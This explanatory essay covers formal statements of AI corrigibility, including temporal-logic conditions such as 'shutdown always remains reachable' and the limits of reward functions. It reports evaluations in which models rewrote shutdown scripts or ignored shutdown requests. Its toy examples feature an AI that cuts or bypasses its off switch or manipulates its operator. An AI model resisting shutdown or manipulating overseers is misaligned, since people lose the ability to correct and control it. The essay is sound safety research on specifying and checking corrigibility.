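# Formalizing corrigibility and option preservation as properties over possible futures

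## Corrigibility, lock-in and power-seeking, and three ways to state them

An AI system is corrigible if people can correct it or shut it down and it does not interfere. Ordinary software is corrigible by default, because a programmer who finds a bug can stop the program and change it. The concern is that a more capable system could prevent this, for example by disabling the shutdown code or talking the operator out of using it. To prove or even check that a system won't do such things, researchers need an exact statement of the requirement. This is awkward to write because the requirement concerns what people *could* do, while much of the standard mathematics of AI agents describes what happens.

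A consensus statement on AI safety research priorities, released after an international meeting in Singapore in May 2026, came with ten principles for managing AI agents. Under the principle on interruptibility, human operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. Current models sometimes do tamper with such mechanisms. In Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an outside evaluation commissioned by the Chinese company DeepSeek, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 percent with them. These figures should be read with some caution, because the model often showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested.

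### The four conditions of corrigibility

The standard account comes from a workshop paper by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of Oxford. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they list four conditions as the least it must meet:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
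2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least it tells the programmers.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Any agent it creates has to be corrigible too.

An agent may violate any of these if it picks whatever actions score best by its present goals. If its programmers want to give it different goals, the change will usually look bad by the present ones, so the agent has a reason to prevent it, even if it knows that the programmers made a mistake the first time.

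Soares and colleagues think an agent should have no incentive to deceive its programmers, block the shutdown button or do anything similar, rather than be penalized for doing so. If a penalized agent still gains from misleading its programmers, it will look for some exotic way of influencing their beliefs that the written definition of "deception" doesn't cover. Even if the search fails, the programmers have built a machine that looks for ways around them. Soares and colleagues admit that nobody knew how to build an agent without the incentive.

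Later work mostly starts from the same list. *Human Control* (2023) quotes it in full. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets most of it aside and requires only that the agent shut down on request and not try to prevent the request. This narrowing loses something, but Soares and colleagues also narrowed the problem to shutdown. Shutting a system down is a crude way of correcting it, and they studied it as a small model of correction in general. They did not plan to put shutdown buttons on real agents.

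The fourth condition differs from the others because it concerns an ability of the programmers. Tolerating, not deceiving and repairing are things an agent does, and an observer with a complete record of events could look for them there. The programmers' ability may never show up in that record, because they have it even when they don't use it.

### Lock-in and power-seeking

Lock-in is entry into a set of states from which some important alternative can no longer be reached. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a political case. A ruler who depends on human soldiers and officials has to keep a fairly large coalition loyal, and human loyalty wavers. With automated armies and bureaucracies, the ruler would need a much smaller coalition, and AI supporters might stay loyal permanently. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models people and AI systems that defer to one another,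 and uses "lock-in" to mean the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. Both cases count as lock-in only if they are irreversible, so a government that wins every election for fifty years has not locked anything in if the voters could still remove it.

Power-seeking is the pursuit of means that serve a wide range of goals, such as money, computing capacity, influence or staying switched on. The classic reason to expect it is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate aims make an agent more likely to succeed across many final goals and situations. The usual example is self-preservation, which includes avoiding shutdown.

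Thorstad objects that the argument too quickly concludes that an agent will do something because it would help the agent achieve a goal. An agent may have many goals, and one of them could be respect for human preferences, which could weigh against resisting. Predicting resistance therefore requires further premises about what the agent's goals are and how much each one weighs. This seems right about prediction, but it doesn't affect the notion of power, which concerns what an agent could achieve, whether or not it tries.

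A single act can also raise all three worries. An AI that destroys its own off switch keeps the means to pursue its goals and takes away its programmers' ability to stop it. If nobody can undo the damage, it has locked that situation in.

### States, paths and the tree of futures

Comparing ways to state these properties requires a model of what can happen. The simplest is a transition system, which consists of a set of states and the moves from one state to another. A state describes everything relevant at one moment, for instance "the AI is running and its switch works". A path is one complete course of events through the system. By convention, every path is infinite, so if nothing more happens, the last state repeats forever.

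The tree of possible futures starts at a given state and has a branch for every available move, then a branch for every move available after that, and so on without end. A path is a single route up the tree. The distinction matters here because the tree includes the moves that were available but not taken, which a single path leaves out.

A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each state. Fixing the AI's policy removes the branches of the tree that the AI would never take, but keeps the branches for everyone else's choices.

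A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a transition system that gives, for each state and each action of the agent, a reward and the probabilities of the possible next states. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones, which keeps the total finite. An MDP has only one decision-maker, so if the AI shares its world with a human, she is part of the environment and her choices are represented as probabilities.

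### The switch example

A very small transition system is enough to show where the ways of stating corrigibility differ. In it, an AI works, and a human gets the chance to switch it off at regular intervals.

| State | Situation | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| W | The AI works with its switch connected | AI: "continue" to H |
| H | The human is at the switch | Human: "press" to S, or "wait" to W |
| S | The AI is off for good | None; S repeats |

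That is the basic version. Two further moves for the AI at W are optional extras, and each brings a new state with it.

| Optional move at W | Leads to | Moves from there |
|---|---|---|
| "bypass" | B: the AI works around its switch | AI: "repair" to W, or "stay" in B |
| "cut" | C: the AI works and the switch is gone | None; C repeats |

In the basic version the AI's only action is "continue", so the human alone determines the path. The path runs W, H, W, H and so on, ending in S if she presses at some point and going on forever if she waits every time.

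### One wish in three forms

We want people always to be able to switch the AI off. The three ways of stating this differ when the human is content with the AI and chooses to wait at every opportunity to switch it off.

The first kind of condition applies to each path, for example that the AI eventually shuts off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a criterion like this. It counts an agent that eventually shuts down as not resisting shutdown, and concedes that such an agent may resist for a while first. We only wanted shutdown to be possible, but this condition requires it to happen. The contented human's path W, H, W, H… therefore fails, even though the switch works and she has had every chance to use it.

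A more sensible candidate is that whenever the human presses, the AI goes off. The contented human's path passes because she never presses. But if the AI has the move "cut" and uses it, the path W, C, C, C… also passes, because nobody presses there either.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded software tasks to test whether seven AI models would stop. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8, 3.6 or 1.4 percent of the time, depending on the set of tasks. However, the researchers point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to shut down would score as fully compliant.

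We can also try to state corrigibility with a reward. The AI earns 1 point for every step in which it runs, whatever the state, and *r* points for every step in which it is off. Suppose there is some chance that the shutdown switch will be pressed. If *r* is below 1, an AI that can disable the switch does better by disabling it. If *r* is above 1, it does better to leave the switch working, or to provoke a press if it can. Soares and colleagues proved a general version of this in a model with three time steps, where an AI can benefit from preventing the press if the payoff for shutdown is too low, or from causing it if the payoff is too high.

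But if the human never presses the switch, the AI never receives *r*. It earns 1 point per step whether the switch is connected or gone, so the reward gives it no reason to prefer one to the other.

A designer can break the tie by subtracting 5 points for every step in C, or repair the path condition by adding "and the AI never enters C". Both repairs work in this system because the designer has already checked that no move out of C leads to S, and has written the answer in by hand. If the designer wired a second switch to C, the same penalty would punish a harmless state. No fixed reward function can express the wish correctly for every environment.

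The last form is a condition on the tree. From every state the system can reach, some path must lead to S. The temporal logic formula for this is AG EF off. The condition holds in the basic version. From H, the human can press. From W, the AI continues to H, where she can press. In S, the AI is already off. Her contentment makes no difference, because the condition requires only that the branch exist, not that she take it. Adding "cut" makes the condition fail, because the AI can then reach C, and no path leads from C to S.

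The condition fails even if the AI would never cut its switch, because it covers everything the AI could do. Testing a particular policy requires first pruning the tree of branches that the policy never takes. The condition then holds again under "always continue" but fails under a policy that cuts the switch.

A tree built from an MDP has to include every move available to people, including those they will never make. If a human never presses the switch, pressing has probability zero, so a tree that keeps only branches with positive probability will omit the branch to S, even though nobody has tampered with the switch.

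So the tree condition distinguishes a connected switch from a missing one, which the reward and the two simple path conditions could not do on their own. It still falls short of corrigibility, because the human may be content only as a result of the AI lying to her. Shutdown is then just as reachable, but the AI violates the second of the four conditions.

The move "bypass" causes a different problem. A path still leads from B to S, in which the AI repairs the switch and continues to H, where the human presses it. The condition therefore holds on the unpruned tree. But if the human changes her mind while the AI is in B, she has no move there, and shutdown depends on the AI deciding to repair the switch.

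## The logic of "shutdown always remains reachable"

AG EF off is a formula of temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing how things change over time. The philosopher Arthur Prior began it in the 1950s as a logic of tenses. Computer scientists took it up after Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for specifying programs that run without end. Some temporal logics describe single paths, and others describe the tree of possible futures. Only a logic of the tree can express the requirement that shutdown always remains reachable, and this has a short proof.

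### Formulas for single paths

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes single paths. Its formulas start from labels such as "off", which is true in state S of the switch example and false in every other state. LTL has "and", "or", "not" and "if… then" (written →), along with these operators:

| Formula | True of a path if |
|---|---|
| X p | p holds in the next state |
| F p | p holds now or in some later state |
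| G p | p holds now and in every later state |
| p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds in every state before that |

F off is true of the path W, H, S, S… and false of W, H, W, H…, where the human waits forever. The operators can be combined, so G F p means that p is true infinitely often.

A system satisfies an LTL formula if every path from its starting state does. People who use a linear formula as a specification usually leave this "for all paths" unstated, as Emerson and Lei (1985) point out in *Modalities for Model Checking*.

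LTL is a popular way to give goals to robots and learning agents. It can express periodic tasks, sequences of conditional tasks, and reaching a target while avoiding hazards (Shao, 2025, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*). These are all path properties, as is everything else LTL can express.

### Building AG EF off

Computation tree logic (CTL), introduced by Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in 1981, has formulas that are true or false of a state. It uses the same operators as LTL, but each must follow a letter showing which paths it covers, A for all paths from the current state or E for at least one. Lecture slides from ENS Paris-Saclay explain EF p as "p is possible" and AF p as "p is unavoidable". At W in the basic version of the switch example, shutdown is possible but not unavoidable, because the human may wait forever.

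In the formula AG EF off, the label "off" marks S. EF off is true in a state if some path from there leads to S, and a state that is already off counts. AG requires EF off to hold in every state on every path. Slides from the University of Padua contain a fully written-out formula of this shape. For "off", it means that from every position on every path from the start, some path reaches "off" at some point.

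The new path starts at the state the old one has reached but can then diverge from it, so a contented human who waits forever does not violate the property.

The table gives the verdicts state by state. A dash means that the version doesn't have that state.

| State | EF off | AG EF off, basic | AG EF off, with "bypass" | AG EF off, with "cut" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | yes | yes | yes | no |
| H | yes | yes | yes | no |
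| S | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | – | yes | – |
| C | no | – | – | no |

With "cut" available, EF off is still true at W, because the AI may leave its switch alone, but AG EF off is false there. AG EF off is also false at H, because the human may wait, which gives the AI another chance to cut.

"Some path" treats everyone's moves alike, so B passes even though only the AI can act there. Logics of strategic ability replace it with a condition on what a chosen group can bring about, whatever the others do, as Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reasoning About Strategies*.

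The same pattern also appears outside AI shutdown. *Formal Specification* (Tripakis, 2019) gives the examples of a system that can recover from any fault and one that can return to its initial state from any state it reaches. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses nearly the same instruction, always to be able to return to the start, as an example task for a learning agent.

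### Why no path property is equivalent to it

Suppose some path property φ were equivalent to AG EF off. Then in every system, all paths from the start state would satisfy φ exactly when AG EF off held at that state.

1. In the basic version AG EF off holds at W, so every path from W satisfies φ.
2. One of those paths is W, H, W, H…, on which the human waits every time.
3. Now delete the move "press". The system has only one path from W left, and it is the same W, H, W, H….
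4. That path satisfies φ, so all paths of the smaller system do, and AG EF off should hold in it.
5. But no path now leads from W or H to S, so AG EF off fails.

This is a contradiction, so there is no such φ.

The proof doesn't depend on how φ is defined, which could be by an LTL formula, by a rule that no one could write down, or by an arbitrary collection of approved paths. A more expressive language for describing paths therefore wouldn't help.

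Deleting moves while leaving every state at least one can only remove paths, so whatever was true of all the paths remains true of those that are left. *Which branching-time properties are effectively linear?* (2001) calls formulas that stay true under such deletions *sub-linear*. Engineers rely on this when they show that a loose design never does anything harmful and conclude that a stricter version won't either.

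That inference fails for AG EF off, which can hold on the whole tree but not under every policy. Deleting "cut" makes the property true again, but deleting "press" makes it false. A policy also deletes moves. In the version with "bypass", the whole tree passes, but the pruned tree fails if the AI's policy is to bypass the switch and then stay in B forever.

Two systems can even have the same possible logs and differ on AG EF off. Suppose a log records only whether the AI is on or off at each step. In the basic version, the log is either "on" forever, or "on" for an even number of steps and "off" from then on. Adding "cut" adds no new log, because an AI with no switch stays on. The two versions therefore satisfy exactly the same LTL formulas about "off", but shutdown always remains reachable only in the basic version. The slides from ENS Paris-Saclay use a similar pair of systems to show that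 LTL cannot express possibility.

The argument goes back to Lamport's *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"* (1980), which compares two sets of executions, one contained in the other. In *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited* (1986), Emerson and Halpern accepted the mathematics but objected that no ordinary program generates sets like his. In a real program, what can happen next depends only on the current state, so if two executions pass through the same state, following one up to that state and the other from there should also be a possible execution. Lamport's sets didn't always include these combined executions. Emerson and Halpern therefore proved the result again for EF p by deleting the only transition between the states of a two-state system, and the proof with the switch has the same form.

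Lamport returned to the subject in *Proving Possibility Properties* (1998). No linear formula means "always possibly p" in every system, but for any particular system one can write a linear formula that is valid exactly when the system has the property. This is done by including a description of the system in the formula. Adding "and the AI never enters C" to a path condition was a small case of the same method. Both formulas need rewriting whenever someone rewires the switch.

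### The nearest path statements

Some path properties come close to expressing that shutdown always remains reachable. "Off eventually" is F off. If paths record moves as well as states, "off whenever pressed" is G (pressed → F off). Lamport gives this as the general form of a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens, here that every request is eventually followed by a response. A more careful attempt is G F (at switch or off), which requires that the human keep getting back to her switch unless the AI is off.

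| Version | F off | G (pressed → F off) | G F (at switch or off) | AG EF off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | no | yes | yes | yes |
| With "bypass" | no | yes | no | yes |
| With "cut" | no | yes | no | no |
| Without "press" | no | yes | yes | no |

`F off` is too strong a requirement, as the example of the contented human showed. It fails in all four versions, so it doesn't distinguish a good switch from a missing one.

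One could weaken it with a fairness assumption, the assumption that anything that gets endless chances to happen eventually does. Here, that means a human who keeps returning to the switch eventually presses it. If F off is required only of paths that meet this assumption, it passes in the basic version and fails with "cut", as it should. But if "press" is deleted, no path meets the assumption, so there are no paths to check and the requirement passes. The assumption is also false of a human who never presses the switch because she is happy with her AI.

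"Off whenever pressed" is too weak because it holds in every version, including the one in which nobody can press anything. Requiring the human to get back to the switch correctly fails in "cut", but it would hold if she kept returning forever to a switch that does nothing. It also fails in "bypass" because the AI might stay in B. That may well be the better result for an AI that works around its switch, but AG EF off holds in "bypass".

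AG EF off also has a gap, because it can hold even if the AI sometimes ignores a press and carries on to W. As long as a later press could still succeed, some path leads to S from every state, which is all the formula requires. "Off whenever pressed" would rule this out, because it fails if the human could press repeatedly and have every press ignored. A reasonable specification should contain both conditions, so that the switch works when she uses it and shutdown remains possible when she doesn't.

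### Checking it by searching backwards

In the early 1980s Clarke and Emerson, and separately Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis, worked out how a computer can check a finite transition system against a temporal formula, a technique known as model checking. The part needed for AG EF off is simple:

1. Put every "off" state into a set Z and onto a to-do list.
2. Take a state off the list and look at each move that leads into it. If the state where the move begins isn't in Z yet, add it to Z and to the list.
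3. Repeat until the list is empty. Z now holds exactly the states from which some path leads to shutdown.
4. Search forward from the start to find every reachable state. AG EF off holds if all of them are in Z.

In the switch example with "bypass" and "cut" both available, Z begins as {S}. The only move into S from another state is "press" from H, so we add H. The only move into H comes from W, so we add W. Moves into W come from H, which is already in Z, and from B through "repair", so we add B. Moves into B come only from W and B, which are both already in Z, so the list is now empty and the final Z is {S, H, W, B}.

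The forward search from W finds all five states, and C is not in Z, so AG EF off fails. The search also gives a counterexample, the single move from W to C, after which shutdown is unreachable. Without "cut", the forward search finds only W, H, S and B, and the property holds.

Replacing step 4 with a second backward search gives the verdict at every state, not only at the start. Gunter's (2026) course notes on CTL define AG p as "not EF not p", so AG EF off fails at any state with a path to a state outside Z. The search starts from C and finds W, then finds H and B from W. AG EF off therefore holds only at S.

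Each search handles a state or a move at most once, so the work grows in proportion to the number of states plus the number of moves. The example has nine moves, including those that repeat a state, and the first backward search checks seven of them. For CTL formulas in general, the work is proportional to the size of the system times the length of the formula, according to slides from ENS Paris-Saclay. The size of the system is usually the problem, because thirty components that can each be on or off have more than a billion combined states.

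The search may never finish for systems with infinitely many states, so Lamport uses proof for these instead. One of his examples has two whole numbers, x and y, which both start at 0. Each step raises or lowers either x or y by one, but y can change only while x is 0. Lamport shows that y can always still become 17 by giving a recipe that works after any finite history, which is to bring x to 0 and then move y to 17. "Press at the next opportunity" is the same kind of recipe for the basic version of the switch example.

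### Linear or branching time

The idea of possible futures as a tree predates model checking. In September 1958 Saul Kripke, then a high-school student in Omaha, wrote to Prior that if the future isn't determined, moments form a tree rather than a line. Vardi quotes the letter in *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic* (2025), in his history of computer scientists' later debate over whether to treat time as a tree or a line.

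Lamport's 1980 paper started that debate. In a later note on the paper, he recalls a seminar at Stanford where Pnueli's logic confused people because "always" and "eventually" had their everyday meanings. In that logic, if it doesn't always rain, then it eventually stops raining. His title refers to the question of whether something that is "not never" true must be true at "some time". This holds on a single path, but not necessarily on a tree. For example, the contented human's AI may never be shut down, even though its shutdown is not ruled out.

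Lamport thought that trees suit algorithms that explore many possibilities at once. For concurrent programs, in which several processes run side by side, he preferred linear time because only one of the possible orders of events occurs. He also argued that his branching logic could not express fairness assumptions, and that programmers commonly prove that p eventually happens by assuming it never does and deriving a contradiction. This method relies on p either happening eventually or never happening.

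Under Lamport's branching version of that principle, p is either unavoidable or impossible. This is plainly wrong, since shutdown is neither in the basic version of the switch example. Emerson and Halpern replied that he had translated the principle badly. In the right version, on every path, p either happens eventually or never happens, which is always true. They wrote it in CTL*, a larger language that allows A or E before any linear formula and can also express his fairness assumptions.

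CTL needs the extension to CTL* because it can't express some properties of paths. Consider an AI on standby that may wake once, run for one step and then go off for good, and count standby as "off". On every path the AI is off forever from some point on, which is F G off in LTL. The nearest CTL formula, AF AG off, is false, because an AI that stays on standby forever can always still wake. Emerson and Halpern proved that no CTL formula is equivalent to this kind of property. LTL and CTL can each express things that the other can't, and CTL* contains both. Emerson and Lei showed that checking CTL* takes about as much computation as checking LTL.

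Emerson and Halpern conceded that linear-time logic is generally enough for verifying a finished program, since the programmer usually wants something to hold on every path. They needed branching-time logic for specifications that must guarantee alternatives. Their example is a process that serves a keyboard. It must be able to wait forever for a keystroke and also be able to receive one. The obvious linear-time formula requires only that each path do one or the other, so it is satisfied by a degenerate program in which a keystroke always comes. Similarly, someone building a system to satisfy only "off whenever pressed" could leave out the switch.

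Lamport remained unconvinced that possibility properties reveal much about a real system. Everyone knows that a user can press the q key, he wrote in 1998, so there is little point in proving it. He accepted that such a proof can check the mathematical model, because a model in which nobody can press the key is wrong. He later made the same point about a cash machine. Specification writers still take an interest in possibility, and Wayne (2026) mentions some discussion of adding it to TLA+, the specification language based on Lamport's logic.

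Vardi made the main attack on CTL in *Branching vs. Linear Time* (2001). CTL dominated industrial use at the time, partly because checking CTL formulas takes little computation. Vardi argued that CTL is unintuitive, makes it hard to verify a large system part by part, and doesn't fit methods that combine formal proof with simulation. He also thought LTL was too weak, but wanted to extend it within linear time. Industry largely moved to linear time. According to Vardi's history, the hardware specification standard PSL is built on linear time, with a branching extension added to acknowledge IBM's rival proposal. In 2009 even Clarke wrote in an email that he no longer wanted to be considered a proponent of branching time.

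None of this affects the proof that path properties can't express AG EF off. Chip designers mostly want to know that a circuit will respond, which a linear formula can express. Vardi's point about simulation does apply to AI, and it is a real drawback. A simulation produces one path at a time, so a tester can watch an AI run for as long as she likes without learning whether an unused switch would have worked.

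Lamport's keyboard argument applies less well to shutdown. He wanted models to allow events "that the system cannot prevent", such as someone pressing q in a text editor. But an AI that can disable its own off switch can prevent the human from using it, so whether the human can still use it depends on the system and needs to be checked.

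## Why a fixed reward function cannot state it for every environment

A reward function gives a designer more flexibility than a path property because it can score a path rather than only pass or fail it. Many learning agents also train on rewards. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy to collect more. A common working assumption in the field, the reward hypothesis, is that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected total of some such reward. If so, some reward function should be able to express "keep shutdown reachable".

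For any known environment, a designer can write a reward that penalizes exactly the states from which shutdown is unreachable, but no single reward does this in all environments.

### Rewards that depend on what is possible

An ordinary reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to action a in state s. The transition function τ gives the probability of each next state after that action, so it determines which moves are possible. A policy's score is its expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1. R depends only on s and a, so it stays the same when τ changes.

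Skalse and Abate use the term *modal task* for instructions about what is possible, such as always being able to return to the start. The word comes from philosophy, where modal facts concern what could or must be so, such as that the Eiffel Tower could be painted green, and categorical facts concern what is actually so, such as that it is brown. They express modal tasks with a modal reward R(s, a, τ), where τ is the transition function. One of their examples gives 1 point for reaching a goal and subtracts 1 point if the agent ever enters a state with no way back to the start.

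In the switch example, a modal version of the penalty on C subtracts 5 points for every step in a state from which no path leads to S. If a designer wires a second switch to C, τ changes and the penalty on C disappears, although no one has edited the reward.

Skalse and Abate's Theorem 3 has two halves:

- For any modal reward and any one transition function, some ordinary reward ranks all policies in the same order.
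- No ordinary reward does so for every transition function, unless the modal reward is vacuous.

The positive half holds because, once τ is fixed, R(s, a, τ) varies only with s and a, so it is an ordinary reward. The negative half is true by definition, because "vacuous" means that some ordinary reward gives the same ranking under every τ. For instance, an ordinary reward multiplied by a positive number that depends on τ would be vacuous, since the multiplication never changes the order. So the theorem leaves open whether "always be able to return" is vacuous, and we need an example to settle that.

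### Two rooms, one way back

An agent starts in a hall, from which it can enter room A or room B. In a room it can stay or try the door. In the environment "A-open", the door of room A leads back to the hall, but the door of room B locks behind the agent, so trying it does nothing. In "B-open", the door of room B leads back to the hall and the door of room A locks. The two environments have the same states and actions and differ only in τ.

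Let the modal reward take away 1 point for every step the agent spends in a state from which it can't get back to the hall, with γ = 0.9. An agent that stays in a locked room loses 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, which comes to 9 points. Now compare two policies, each of which enters a room and stays there:

| Policy | Any ordinary reward, in either environment | Modal reward, A-open | Modal reward, B-open |
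|---|---|---|---|
| Enter A and stay | x | 0 | −9 |
| Enter B and stay | y | −9 | 0 |

Here x is R(hall, enter A) + 9 × R(A, stay), and y is the same sum for room B. Neither policy tries a door, so each produces the same states and actions in both environments, and x and y stay the same. If x is greater than y, the ordinary reward ranks the policies wrongly in B-open. If y is greater, it ranks them wrongly in A-open, and if they are equal, it is wrong in both. No ordinary reward therefore ranks the policies correctly in both environments, so the modal reward is not vacuous.

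The argument does not require R to depend only on the current state and action. A reward that depends on the whole history so far would also fail, as would any other score calculated from the path, because the paths are identical. This is the same argument as the one about the deleted "press" move, with scores in place of verdicts. A shutdown version has an AI that can work at either of two sites, only one of which has a working off switch, and a human who never presses it.

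A transition function can easily change like this, because agents often train in a simulator and then work in the real world, where the same action may lead to a different state. Skalse and Abate suggest that modal instructions might be more robust to such changes. An agent that learns to avoid risky states, and not only unsafe ones, has some margin of safety if the real risk is higher than in the simulator.

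A fixed reward of 1 point for every step in the hall comes close. In A-open, the best policy repeatedly enters room A and comes straight back, for a total of about 5.3 points, while entering room B gets only the first point. In B-open, the best policy chooses room B. This reward leads to the right room in both environments, but only because the agent is rewarded for actually returning. An agent with work to do in the room would have to keep leaving it. The reward also gives "enter A and stay" and "enter B and stay" 1 point each in every environment. The equivalent for shutdown would be to reward the AI for being off, which would give it a reason to get itself switched off.

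### What it means to express a task

The negative result depends on defining a "task" as a ranking of all policies. If a task is instead a single policy, a reward function can express it as long as the policy is deterministic and stationary, meaning that it picks one action in each state and ignores the past. The designer gives 0 for the policy's action in each state and −1 for any other, so only an agent that always follows the policy scores 0, whatever τ is. In the switch example, giving 0 for "continue" and −1 for "cut" makes "always continue" the best policy. To write such a reward, the designer must already know what the agent should do in every state.

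Skalse and Abate prefer rankings because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. A reward should therefore also correctly order the imperfect policies that training might produce. This is a good reason, but the standard is demanding because a reward can fail it by misordering two policies that no training run would ever produce. Training could produce the policies in the two rooms, though, since an agent with a job in a room would enter it and stay there.

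A task can also be a set of acceptable policies. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies tasks of this kind, along with rankings of policies and rankings of paths. For each kind, it shows that there are tasks no ordinary reward can express, even in one known environment. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Going north everywhere is acceptable and so is going east everywhere, but a reward that makes both optimal also makes it optimal to go north in some squares and east in others.

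Keeping shutdown reachable can run into the same problem. Suppose the AI moves between two posts, P and Q. At each post it can go to the human, who may press the switch or send it back to either post at random, or it can go to the other post. It starts at P or Q with equal chance. Three of its four policies are acceptable:

| At P, go to | At Q, go to | Shutdown stays reachable under the policy |
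|---|---|---|
| the human | the human | yes |
| the human | P | yes |
| Q | the human | yes |
| Q | P | no |

Under the last policy, the AI moves back and forth between the posts forever and the human never gets a turn. But if a reward makes all three acceptable policies optimal, then going to Q is optimal at P and going to P is optimal at Q, so doing both is optimal too. No reward therefore makes exactly the three acceptable policies optimal. This doesn't contradict the positive half of Theorem 3, because a modal reward depends on τ and not on the agent's policy. It can express AG EF off for the whole tree, but not for the tree pruned to one policy.

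Under a looser standard, where the acceptable policies only have to score better than the unacceptable one and need not tie for first place, a reward of 1 point for each visit to the human works. Abel and colleagues draw the same distinction using an abstract example with the same pattern. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a known finite environment or detects that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

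Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but none that works in both. Their example has two states. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the second, the effects are swapped. The agent should take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. This leads it to state 1 in the first environment and to state 2 in the second, so no reward based on the state alone works in both. A reward that also depends on the action works in both if it gives 1 point for the correct action in each state. Abel and colleagues suspected that examples also exist for rewards that depend on the action. The two rooms provide one for rankings, although there the correct ranking changes with the environment.

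In the most extensive comparison of ways to specify objectives, *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 formalisms, including ordinary rewards, LTL and rewards with a finite memory. They count one formalism as able to express another if, in each environment separately, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. This standard allows a different specification for each environment. Modal rewards are not among the 17, and by this standard they would add nothing to ordinary rewards, because of the positive half of Theorem 3. They have an advantage only when one reward has to serve in several environments.

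Even by this more lenient standard, LTL and ordinary rewards can each express rankings that the other can't. An LTL formula is either true or false of a path, so it can't put three deterministic policies in strict order in a deterministic environment. With an ordinary reward, a tiny change in a policy can change its score only slightly. Suppose the AI in the switch example has a one-in-a-million chance of cutting its switch each time it is at W, and the human never presses. Given unlimited time, the AI is certain to cut the switch, so the probability that it never enters C drops from 1 to 0, but with a typical discount factor the expected penalty barely changes.

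### Turner's three places

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner reached a related result about correction in *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*. He calls an agent corrigible if it lets people change its policy and has no incentive to manipulate them into doing so.

The environment has three places, A, B and C. The agent starts at B and acts for ten steps, and its reward depends only on its final state. People plan to correct the agent after the first step, and once corrected it must go to A. It can prevent the correction only by using its first step to "disable" it, after which it can move freely. The agent is *weakly corrigible* if some optimal policy avoids "disable", and *strictly corrigible* if every optimal policy does.

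Suppose the reward can depend on whether people have corrected the agent. There are then four possible endings: corrected at A, or uncorrected at A, B or C. If each ending has a different reward, "corrected at A" ranks highest in 1/4 of the possible orderings, and the agent is strictly corrigible only in those. If the reward depends only on the place, A ranks highest in 1/3 of the orderings. Even then the agent is only weakly corrigible, because it could do equally well by disabling the correction and walking to A itself. With n places, the fractions are 1/(n + 1) and 1/n. They show how few reward functions favor a given correction, but they aren't estimates of how often a trained system would resist, because people don't choose reward functions at random.

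In these cases the agent accepts the correction only because it leads to the ending the agent already valued most. People want corrections to work when the agent's goal is wrong, so Turner asks for an agent that would accept a correction to any of the three places.

If the reward depends only on the place, strict corrigibility is impossible, since "corrected at A" can't be worth more than "uncorrected at A". Weak corrigibility to all three corrections requires each place to have the highest reward, so the rewards must all be equal, and the agent has no reason to prefer one place to another.

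If the reward can also depend on correction, a designer can give every corrected ending a higher reward than every uncorrected one, say 10, 11 and 12 against 1, 2 and 3. The agent is then strictly corrigible to all three corrections. But if the environment changes so that people correct the agent only if it manipulates them into doing so, the agent does best under the same rewards by manipulating them. Soares and colleagues found the same dilemma with the payoff for shutdown. As with the two rooms, the problem arises because the right behavior depends on the environment, while the reward function stays the same in all of them.

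"VNM" stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern, who proved that preferences between gambles that satisfy a few axioms are equivalent to maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Turner's corrigible agent would have to prefer corrected endings in one environment and not in the other, which no fixed utility over final states allows. The theorem also allows outcomes to be whole paths, which is how Subramani and colleagues apply it. "Corrected after manipulation" and "corrected without manipulation" are then different outcomes, and an agent can consistently prefer one to the other, so whether its preferences are incoherent depends on how much an outcome includes.

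Turner says he chose a cautious title because *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent* proves the result only for this particular MDP. He also considers rewarding the agent at every step, which would let a designer penalize "disable" directly, but calls that a prohibition and not a deep solution. He has since warned against treating rewards as goals at all, since in training a reward mainly determines how the agent's policy changes, and the resulting agent may not pursue it. The warning is fair for predictions about trained agents, because even an agent trained on a perfect specification could learn to do something else. The results above concern what a reward specifies.

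### Preferences over future states and other preferences

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes preferences over future states from all other preferences. An agent with only preferences over future states chooses between plans by what the world will be like after each plan is finished, usually long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. Byrnes suspects that an agent with only preferences over future states can't be corrigible. For example, it could satisfy the preference "the humans will end up in control" by taking control now and handing it back later, which the preference "the humans will remain in control" would rule out.

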